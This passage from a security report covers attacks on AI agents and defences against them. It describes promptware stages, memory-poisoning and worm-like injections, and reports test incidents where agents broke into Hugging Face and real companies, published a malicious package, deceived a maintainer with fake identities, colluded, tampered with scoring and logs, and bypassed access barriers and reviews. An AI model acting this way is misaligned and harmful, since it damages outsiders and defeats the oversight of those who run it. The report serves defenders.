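Project settings can be dangerous for a similar reason. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536, that let a settings file stored with a project run a command as soon as the agent opened the project. A developer who downloaded someone else's project could lose control of their computer before reading any of the code. A second flaw let attackers redirect the agent's traffic through their own server and capture access keys. Claude Code no longer has either flaw, but Check Point Research warns that Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot also trust project files automatically. Months later, criminals used this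 kind of access in self-spreading malware that installed itself in Claude Code and other AI coding tools as it moved between computers.

### Injections that persist and spread

Brodt and colleagues, who include the security expert Bruce Schneier, argue that "prompt injection" is now too narrow a name for many of these attacks. They propose "promptware", meaning text, images or audio designed to work like malware by exploiting the language model in an application. Computer security specialists often describe an intrusion as a "kill chain", a series of stages that defenders can interrupt. The promptware version has seven:

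1. **Initial access:** the attacker's text enters the context window.
2. **Privilege escalation:** the text gets the model to do something its training or instructions forbid. The paper calls this jailbreaking, even when the text comes from a third party.
3. **Reconnaissance:** the text makes the model look for useful files, tools and accounts. In a conventional attack, much of this work comes before the break-in.
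4. **Persistence:** the instructions survive beyond a single exchange.
5. **Command and control:** the hijacked agent fetches new orders from the attacker.
6. **Lateral movement:** the attack spreads to other agents, programs or people.
7. **Actions on objective:** the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as stealing data, sending money or running code.

An attack can skip stages. A request to forward a document, for example, may need no jailbreak.

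Injected text can persist in a weaker or a stronger form. In the weaker form, it stays in an email, document or calendar entry and takes effect whenever a user's request leads the agent to retrieve it. In the stronger form, it gets into the agent's long-term memory, the notes that a product such as ChatGPT keeps about a user and adds to later conversations, so the instruction returns every time, whatever the subject.

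A researcher demonstrated the stronger form against ChatGPT in September 2024. A web page that ChatGPT visited planted an instruction in its memory, which made it leak the user's data in later conversations. The following month, another demonstration used the memory to make ChatGPT check GitHub repeatedly for new commands, so the attacker could change the agent's orders without reaching the user again. To stop either attack, someone would have had to find and delete the false memory, because blocking the original web page would have left it in place.

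An instruction can also be written to take effect only after a trigger word, as in the earlier example of a calendar invitation that opens a front door. This can defeat a system that stops an agent from changing its plan while it reads untrusted content, because the agent follows the instruction later, while handling an ordinary message from the user.

The clearest demonstration that a prompt injection can spread between agents is Morris II, a 2024 research experiment with email assistants. A malicious email made the assistant copy the attacker's text into the emails it sent, which could then infect the recipients' assistants. AgentHopper, a 2025 research demonstration, spread between coding agents through the repositories they worked on.

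Brodt and colleagues found that attacks involved more stages over time. None of the three incidents from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025 and January 2026. No attack had more than five. Only two achieved command and control through prompts alone, though others used an injection to install conventional malware for the same purpose.

These numbers are weak evidence that real attackers are becoming more sophisticated. The sample is made up of prominent cases, mostly demonstrations, so it partly reflects what researchers chose to try. The counting is also generous. EchoLeak counts as persistent because its email stayed in the mailbox, although ordinary emails do too. The stages are more useful as a checklist for defenders, who can ask what would stop an injection from entering an agent's memory or reaching a second agent after the first defence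 has failed.

### What attackers are doing in the wild

Most figures on malicious use come from companies with a commercial interest in them. Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Check Point and Proofpoint sell protection, so alarming numbers help their business, while Google sells both security services and agents. These companies have mostly measured attempted attacks rather than harm to real users.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Software picked out pages containing phrases typical of injections, Gemini then judged whether the text looked out of place, and people checked the results. Most of the pages the software picked out were articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and instructions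 telling agents to leave the site alone. A few tried to steal data, and others told agents to delete files from the user's computer, but Google considered both kinds crude.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the page counts, so the rise may have started from a very small base. The search could miss unusual wording, and the archive excludes most social media. The search also can't detect attacks sent by email, the channel used against Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT's Deep Research.

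Another study, cited by Check Point Research, scanned 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 injections, or roughly one in 78,000. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers do not display. An agent that reads many pages a day could eventually encounter an injection, but it would probably be a prank or an advertisement.

In March 2026, Unit 42 described 12 cases of prompt injection, in addition to a scam advertisement for "military" glasses that it had first reported in December 2025. The advertisement's page contained 24 injections, all meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked on a real reviewer. Across all its data, 28.6% of injections only tried to produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe for flan, while 14.2% tried to destroy data. Unit 42 grades severity by the requested action, so a bare instruction to delete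 a database counts as critical even if no agent would obey it. It also reports percentages without the number of pages they are based on, and its figure for attempts to get past content moderation is 9.5% in the text but 5.5% in a chart.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* went further by testing whether malicious pages worked. One page, posing as documentation for a programming library, told agents they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, then ran it with 26 different models. Four paid, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two models accepted it as genuine under some conditions, but none did when they also had the real site for comparison.

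The test shows that the payment scam could work on an agent with unrestricted access to money, but not that it had worked on anyone's agent. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the page requested, and the page was also designed to trick human developers.

These reports also overlap, so adding up the vendors' cases would count some attacks twice. Zscaler and Unit 42 both list a fake running-shoe site. Unit 42 had also reported an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal that Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* includes among the findings of another security company, Forcepoint. The repetition may be evidence of organised tools, which is how Forcepoint interpreted finding the same templates on several domains, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt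 injection is taking hold in the wild*.

Check Point Research monitored prompts instead of web pages and found that the share of long prompts its software flagged as malicious rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1%. The company treats long prompts as a sign of indirect injection because agents add whole documents and web pages to their prompts. That is a reasonable guess, but a prompt's length can't be used to tell where an instruction came from. The software might also raise more false alarms as agents process new kinds of documents.

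In July 2026, Proofpoint reported that sellers on underground forums were offering tools that generate malicious emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages for prompt injection, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. It called the techniques experimental and said most public reporting on prompt injection was research or speculation. Two months earlier, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) had reported only a handful of confirmed victims. Darktrace also sells email security, so it has no obvious reason to play the threat down.

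Proofpoint suspects that most criminals have not switched to attacking agents because tricking people still works well. If so, the small number of victims is weak evidence of how well agents can resist. Attacks could become common because more agents have access to money and confidential files, even if agents become harder to fool.

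## Harmful actions that no attacker asked for

An agent can leak data, damage systems or attack strangers even when no attacker has planted text for it to read. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government each disclosed that agents under test had attacked real people or organisations while trying to finish an assigned task. The tests all measured hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, so they are poor evidence of how often an ordinary agent misbehaves, but they show in unusual detail how an agent gets from a legitimate task to an illegitimate action.

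### How an agent exceeds its authority

Sometimes the agent misreads a vague request. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the old test database, and the agent's password also opens the live database, which has a similar name. If the agent picks the wrong one, it deletes the customers' records, even though nobody attacked it and it was trying to follow instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, describes simulated office work with traps of this kind: ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions.

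An agent may also understand the request but work around a barrier to complete it. OpenAI found an example in its training records, in which an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with an "updated" time of noon on April 22, 2025. The site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser had administrator rights, which it used to take control of the machine and change the time. The training process rewarded this, which made similar behaviour more likely.

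A third route is reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the task as its designers intended. In another of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden original, which it then copied. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that every model in one analysis tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. More capable models were not consistently more or less likely to cheat, so AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

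Anthropic (2026) cites a case that occurred outside testing, in which an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the program that the unauthorised Cline release installed. When a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published an article attacking him personally, which Anthropic interprets as an attempt to make him reverse the decision. The agent needed only the ability to publish text without asking anyone first, not a secret or special access.

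### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find a weakness in a program and write a working attack on it. They worked in sandboxes without direct internet access and could install software only through an internal service that fetched packages for them.

Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of them. Agents looked elsewhere for the answers. They used the package service to leave messages for one another, and on July 8 they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in that service. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions and found login credentials that some of its users had exposed online. Between July 11 and 13, they used these credentials together with weaknesses in the company's own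 systems to run code on 41 of its production server processes and download four private code repositories.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that there were about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept the cheats and tried to tamper with logs.

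OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents also ran without the system prompt that tells OpenAI's commercial coding agent to stay within bounds, and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands before they run. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

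The tasks that were never solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, which is good evidence that hopeless tasks pushed them toward forbidden methods. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, so the persistence that makes an agent useful on a long job made these agents more dangerous.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. On July 5, they found that agents had taken over the package service. They took it offline, rebuilt it with some restrictions and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face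 had announced it.

OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running and stopped all training and use of the research model. It now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network restrictions. Automated monitors examine agents' reasoning and actions, and page staff about the most severe cases. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate knowing what the monitors needed to find.

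### Three incidents in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents it found. In each, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The prompt set no limits on where to look. It described a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic ran them without its usual classifiers and monitoring for misuse.

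In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, so in four runs it broke into the real company, where it obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of customer or other production data. It also deleted records, according to Anthropic's later account.

In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into that company's infrastructure.

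In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets when it couldn't reach its own. It broke into one company's application, later concluded that the company was real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. The models had received false information about the internet, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as part of the exercise. In September, after closer study, Anthropic changed its mind, and it now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was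 unable to abort its task.

The evidence of biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then took the year on the system clock, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from several points in the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the results of individual tool calls to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding task. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, so the model could interpret the evidence correctly.

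Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. The model was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop was encouraging but may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most reruns.

When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because that was correct, Anthropic is unsure how far the figures apply to real systems.

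### An attack on a real software project

AISI's incident began with a similar exercise, in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. This time, the testers had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the developers' hacking classifiers were off, and nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations, spread over 10 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions. Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the same figures for Mythos 5.

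In the worst run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. It also planted prompt injections to hijack other people's coding agents, though nobody had hijacked Mythos 5 itself. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed the activity only because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

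In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible to complete by permitted means. The mistake can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the maintainer was a fictional character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took a summary of the run before the attack, the kind that replaces an agent's history when its context window fills. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue in a simulation.

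Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. Yet when the summary contained more than about four additions and the researchers separately asked the model about the situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. When they then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. An agent's answers about its limits therefore don't reliably predict whether it will respect them during a difficult task.

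Five other models also frequently attacked in circumstances where they acknowledged, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and never attacked in these replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, so this result doesn't show how it would behave if it thought nobody was checking.

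When models attacked, their reasoning mentioned possible harm in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5 was also more likely than the others to give bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred from a `CLAUDE.md` file in the project that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers who use coding agents keep such files too.

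Willison found the incident "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet connection and the missing classifiers. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the recent incidents had different causes but that in all of them the testers weren't monitoring the agents. The setup explains how the attack was possible, but not why Mythos 5 kept attacking in the replays despite evidence that it should stop, so AISI needed to look at both the model and the environment.

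AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access for each test. It is also adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks to confirm that each task has a permitted solution.

### How often models overstep in tests

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of whether a model respects limits. The first three rows below give results at the models' highest reasoning setting.

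| What the model did in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to work around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get past a refusal by auto-review | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked off-limits infrastructure during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Took a destructive action in simulated office work, with no policy on when to ask the user | 2.9% | 0% |

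The warnings test is the most relevant to everyday use. Each run begins just after an agent doing professional work has hit a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, and the agent fails if it looks for another way to do what the barrier was meant to prevent. OpenAI cautions that most situations are low-stakes and that the controls in its products would plausibly stop many of the workarounds. Still, Astra failed almost one run in five, so its users can't assume an error message will stop it.

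The test of off-limits infrastructure recreates the incentive behind the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid a second flag in the software surrounding the test, where it was easier to reach than the real one. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that software in 55.4% of runs. Astra made no substantial attacks and solved the assigned task legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

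OpenAI stresses that it chose these tasks to provoke cheating and ran them without hacking safeguards, so the 55.4% rate doesn't measure Astra's behavior in normal use. It also warns that a rate of zero on two planted targets does not prove that Astra would respect every boundary. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. But OpenAI built the warnings and auto-review tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model can't have learned to pass those tests.

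OpenAI also simulated how Astra would handle more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own employees. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave an automated job wider permissions than the task required. These oversteps are minor compared with a break-in, but an organisation is much more likely to encounter them.

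### Which injection defences carry over

Opus 4.7 received its task from people authorized to set it, but chose a harmful way to carry it out when it attacked the real company. Filtering incoming text or separating instructions from data would therefore not have stopped the attack.

The Hugging Face case is a partial exception, because messages from other agents influenced the agents there, and OpenAI considers those messages one of the causes. A filter on messages between agents might have slowed the spread of attack techniques, but it could not have stopped the first agent that looked for a way out.

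Limiting an agent's access helps prevent harmful actions that no attacker asked for, as well as those caused by prompt injection. An agent whose password opens only the test database can't delete the live one by mistake. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that strangers had leaked online, so an organisation has to limit both the credentials it gives an agent and where the agent can look for others.

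Sandboxes also help, and Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test machines had been isolated as planned. But a sandbox has to withstand the agent inside it, and an agent with an impossible task may search skilfully for a gap for hours without any planted text from an attacker to prompt it. OpenAI's sandbox failed at the package service, which was there for a legitimate purpose. Anthropic's was open by mistake, which a simple check of whether the test machines could reach the internet would have revealed. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

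Requiring approval can also prevent harmful actions that no attacker asked for, provided that the approver doesn't rely on the agent's account of the action. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run it tested. The equivalent check in Claude Code would have blocked two of Anthropic's three main incidents. But a different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it judged from that reasoning that the targets were simulated. A reviewer who knew from another source that the machine was online would have been harder to fool.

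Clear instructions also reduce the risk and take almost no effort to write. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope. OpenAI found that its usual production prompt and harness could cut attacks on off-limits infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Operators can also tell an agent what to do when it can't finish a task, and give it a way to stop and report the problem. But Mythos 5 carried out three attacks despite an explicit prohibition, so instructions should not be the only safeguard between an agent and a live system.

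## Listing what an agent reads, holds and can do

Securing an agent starts with listing the untrusted content that can reach it, the private data and credentials it can use, and the actions by which it can change something or send data out. With that list, a security team can work out what an attack or a mistake could do, without predicting how the model will behave. Such a list for Cline's issue-sorting bot, for example, would have shown the route from a stranger's issue to the job that released the software.

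A practical way to build the inventory is to go through the agent's tools one by one. Each tool's entry records who could have written the text it returns, what it can read and with whose credentials, what it can change, and where its output could end up. Memory and standing instructions need entries too, because the harness loads them without a tool call.

The list should cover everything the agent can reach by any route, which may be more than its settings suggest. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a 2025 attack on Google's coding tool, Antigravity, whose file-reading tools were blocked from opening a file of secret keys. The model reasoned that the command line might not have the same restriction and used it to print the file.

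An inventory also goes out of date. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* recommends updating it whenever a model, tool, MCP server, knowledge source, memory or connected agent appears, disappears or changes its capabilities.

### An example assistant

A developer who maintains a public software project might use an assistant with three tools. The email tool can search and open messages but can't send any. The repository tool can read the project's files and issues and edit the files, which are public. The posting tool can send text to any web address, and the developer uses it to announce releases on a forum. It returns only whether the post succeeded, not any text from the site. After each change to the repository, a build server packages the software and publishes it with a release key.

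| Tool | Untrusted content (sources) | Private data and credentials | Changes and outgoing data (sinks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Messages from anyone who has the address | Correspondence, attachments, password-reset links | None |
| Repository | Issues and proposed changes from strangers | The release key, which altered build files could use | Changes software that other people install; makes whatever it writes public |
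| Web posting | None | The developer's forum login | Sends text to any address; posts in the developer's name |

Some of these entries are easy to miss. The mailbox effectively contains credentials, because an attacker can request a password reset for one of the developer's accounts and then try to get the assistant to pass on the link. The repository tool can leak data as well as damage code, since copying a private email into a public file exposes it as much as posting it to a forum. The assistant never handles the release key, but it can change the files that control how the build server uses it.

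### The confused deputy

A stranger who opens an issue can't change the project's code, but the assistant can. If the stranger's text causes the assistant to make a change, the assistant becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. The repository's access check won't detect this, because the request comes from an authorized program with a valid credential.

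OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also distinguishes access from authorisation. A valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised, so security teams also have to verify whom the agent is acting for. The inventory should therefore record whose authority each credential carries and who can influence its use.

An agent with few powers can still give access to a more powerful one. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes a low-privilege agent relaying valid-looking instructions to a high-privilege agent that trusts it. It also describes a manager agent that passes all its access to a worker agent with a narrow task.

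### The lethal trifecta

The best-known rule for reading such an inventory comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He warns against combining three capabilities in one agent:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal the data.

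If an agent has all three, an attacker can easily trick it into fetching private data and sending it out. Willison argues that the only reliable way to prevent this is to remove one of them, and that external communication is usually the easiest to give up. GitHub's official MCP server once provided all three by itself, since it could read public issues, read private repositories and publish what it found in a pull request.

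It is hard to find every way an agent can send data out. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and those messages could contain images stored on outside websites, so opening one could send data to an attacker. Claude's web-fetching tool blocked addresses that the model had composed itself, but until July 2026 it would follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site that asked Claude to find its user's profile by following links one letter at a time. The sequence of pages Claude requested spelled out the user's name, and Paul also extracted the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

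The trifecta covers only data theft. A hostile issue could get the example assistant to put a backdoor in the project without using any private data, so an agent vulnerable to this attack might still pass Willison's test.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to other kinds of damage. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent must have no more than two of these properties within a session:

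- **[A]** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **[B]** It can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **[C]** It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context window, the agent must not work autonomously. It needs, at a minimum, supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

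Meta based the rule partly on one for programmers of Chromium, the software behind the Chrome browser. That rule allows code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*).

Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant [AB] searches the web and knows the user's private details, but a person confirms every booking. A research assistant [AC] can visit any site, but its browser has none of the user's logins. An internal coding agent [BC] can change production systems, but a filter removes material from untrusted authors before the agent reads it.

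Meta's diagram originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that untrusted input and the power to change things can be harmful together even without access to anything sensitive. Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher there, replied that [B] includes every sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. His reply answers the objection, but the rule then depends on judging which systems matter. Someone could easily decide that the example developer's forum login doesn't matter, even though the assistant could use it to post a fake security warning in the developer's name.

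The other pairs have their own dangers. An agent with [A] and [B] can give its user a misleading answer based on planted text. An agent with [B] and [C] can delete the wrong database with no attacker involved. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

Starting a new session may not remove [A] either. If the example assistant reads a hostile issue and writes an instruction into the project's `AGENTS.md` file, a later session will load that instruction even if it never reads an issue. Anything an agent writes after reading untrusted content should therefore count as untrusted too.

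A more practical objection is that most useful agents break both rules. Meta's opening example, an email assistant, has to read strangers' messages, search the user's inbox and send replies. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses will be hard to fit within its rule, such as background jobs where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. This makes the rules harder to follow, but it doesn't make an agent with all three properties any safer. The Rule of Two is easier to follow than the trifecta because it permits such an agent under supervision, but the protection then depends on how good the supervisor is.

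Both rules also assume that an attacker can fool the model. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, of three recent Claude models running in Claude Code with automatic checks on their actions. None of the 720 injection attempts succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that such checks could catch a project whose ordinary-looking test instructions tell the agent to run a malicious package.

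### Sources and sinks

OpenAI uses source and sink analysis to help protect ChatGPT. This method traces routes through the agent instead of counting its properties. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a way to do harm through it. The analyst therefore pairs every source with every sink and works out what an attacker could do with each pair. Private data matters when the harm is theft, but a pair can be dangerous even if the agent has no private data.

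Pairing sources with sinks finds attacks that the trifecta misses, but it takes more work and gives no simple verdict. An agent with ten sources and ten sinks has 100 pairs, and almost any useful agent has at least one that could cause trouble, so the analyst has to rank them by possible damage. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker. A company expects customers to mislead its staff sometimes, so its software limits the refunds a worker can give. A sink with a similarly low limit is less urgent than one with no limit.

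The method also assumes an attacker. To cover rogue actions that no attacker caused, the analyst can review just the list of sinks, since the agent could misuse any of them by mistake.

### Removing one capability from the assistant

The example assistant has two sources (email, and the repository's issues and proposed changes) and two sinks (the repository and web posting). Each source can reach each sink, either to leak the mailbox or to do other damage, which makes eight dangerous paths. The table shows which paths remain when one capability is removed. Under "No repository changes", the assistant can still read the repository.

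| Dangerous path | No email | No repository changes | No web posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile email → private mail → web post | Gone | Remains | Gone |
| Hostile email → private mail → public repository | Gone | Gone | Remains |
| Hostile issue → private mail → web post | Gone | Remains | Gone |
| Hostile issue → private mail → public repository | Gone | Gone | Remains |
| Hostile email → malicious code or build file | Gone | Gone | Remains |
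| Hostile issue → malicious code or build file | Remains | Gone | Remains |
| Hostile email → false post in the developer's name | Gone | Remains | Gone |
| Hostile issue → false post in the developer's name | Remains | Remains | Gone |

Removing email eliminates six paths, including all four that leak mail. A malicious build file could still steal the release key, so the trifecta seems broken only if the inventory omits that key. The assistant also still has all three Rule of Two properties, because it reads strangers' issues and can change a sensitive system.

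If the developer removes web posting, the trifecta remains complete because the assistant can still leak private mail through changes to the public repository. If the developer removes repository changes instead, the assistant can still post the mail to an attacker's site. Removing only one of these capabilities therefore leaves the assistant in need of supervision under the Rule of Two.

If the assistant can neither change repositories nor post to the web, it satisfies both rules and none of the eight paths remains. It can still summarise email and issues, though a hostile message could distort the summary.

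### OWASP's risk list and control standard

The three methods concentrate on one agent and one attacker. For a broader check, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce a list of ten risks, which can be grouped by what they add to an inventory:

- **What the agent reads:** hijacked goals, compromised tools and other suppliers' components, poisoned memory, and forged messages between agents.
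- **What it holds:** abuse of identities and privileges.
- **What it can do:** misuse of legitimate tools, and unexpected code execution.
- **What can go wrong around it:** failures that cascade through connected systems, people who approve harmful actions because the agent explains them convincingly, and rogue agents.

OWASP uses "rogue agents" to mean misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, so the entry doesn't cover all rogue actions. Simple mistakes come under tool misuse, which can result from ambiguous prompts or excessive privileges as well as poisoned inputs, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. A team can use the list to spot omissions, but not to find out which paths exist in its own agent.

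OWASP also keeps a list of risks for applications built on language models, which it updated in September 2026 using data from thousands of incidents. "Excessive agency", or giving a model more power than it needs, is now third. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells agent security, says in the announcement by OWASP (2026) that expert opinion and the incident data agree most clearly on this risk.

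The same announcement reported the donation of the Agent Control Standard to OWASP. Bargury co-created the standard, and he and a Zenity colleague were among the project's coordinators when it launched in May 2026. (Microsoft has a different Agent Control Specification with the same initials.) The standard defines hooks, which are points where the harness reports a step, such as a tool call, to a separate program called a guardian. According to a draft of version 0.1.0, the guardian replies with one of five verdicts: allow, deny, modify, ask or defer.

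The most relevant part for the inventory is the Agent Bill of Materials, a machine-readable list of an agent's models, tools, MCP servers, connected agents, knowledge sources and memory. The harness sends this list to the guardian at the start of a session, before the agent handles any content, and can report changes as they happen. The guardian can then refuse a session that includes a banned tool. Both functions are optional in the draft, so a product can conform to the standard without providing an inventory.

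The draft requires each tool's entry to list a capability, such as deleting files or sending data over the network, which helps identify sinks. It doesn't require an entry to include who can write to a knowledge source or which credentials the agent can use. For the example assistant, an automatic list could include the repository tool, but the developer would still have to record that strangers can write the repository's issues and that its build files lead to the release key.

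## Designing the agent so that untrusted text cannot choose its actions

Removing an agent's tools blocks some attacks, but it also prevents the agent from doing work that needs those tools. An agent can instead keep its tools, with limits on how untrusted text can influence their use. Kim and colleagues observe that an agent becomes easier to hijack as it gets more freedom to decide its own steps, and several designs remove some of that freedom.

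Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six such designs and apply them to ten kinds of application. Their principle is that untrusted content must be unable to trigger any harmful action once an agent has taken it in. They think a general-purpose agent built on current models is unlikely to meet this standard, so each design limits the tasks the agent can do.

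### Fixing the plan in advance

The most restrictive of the six designs, the action selector, uses the model only to match a request to an action on a fixed list. A customer service chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or to the password settings. The model never sees the results of its actions, so text in those results can't influence it. But the developer has to foresee every useful action, and the model can't discuss the results.

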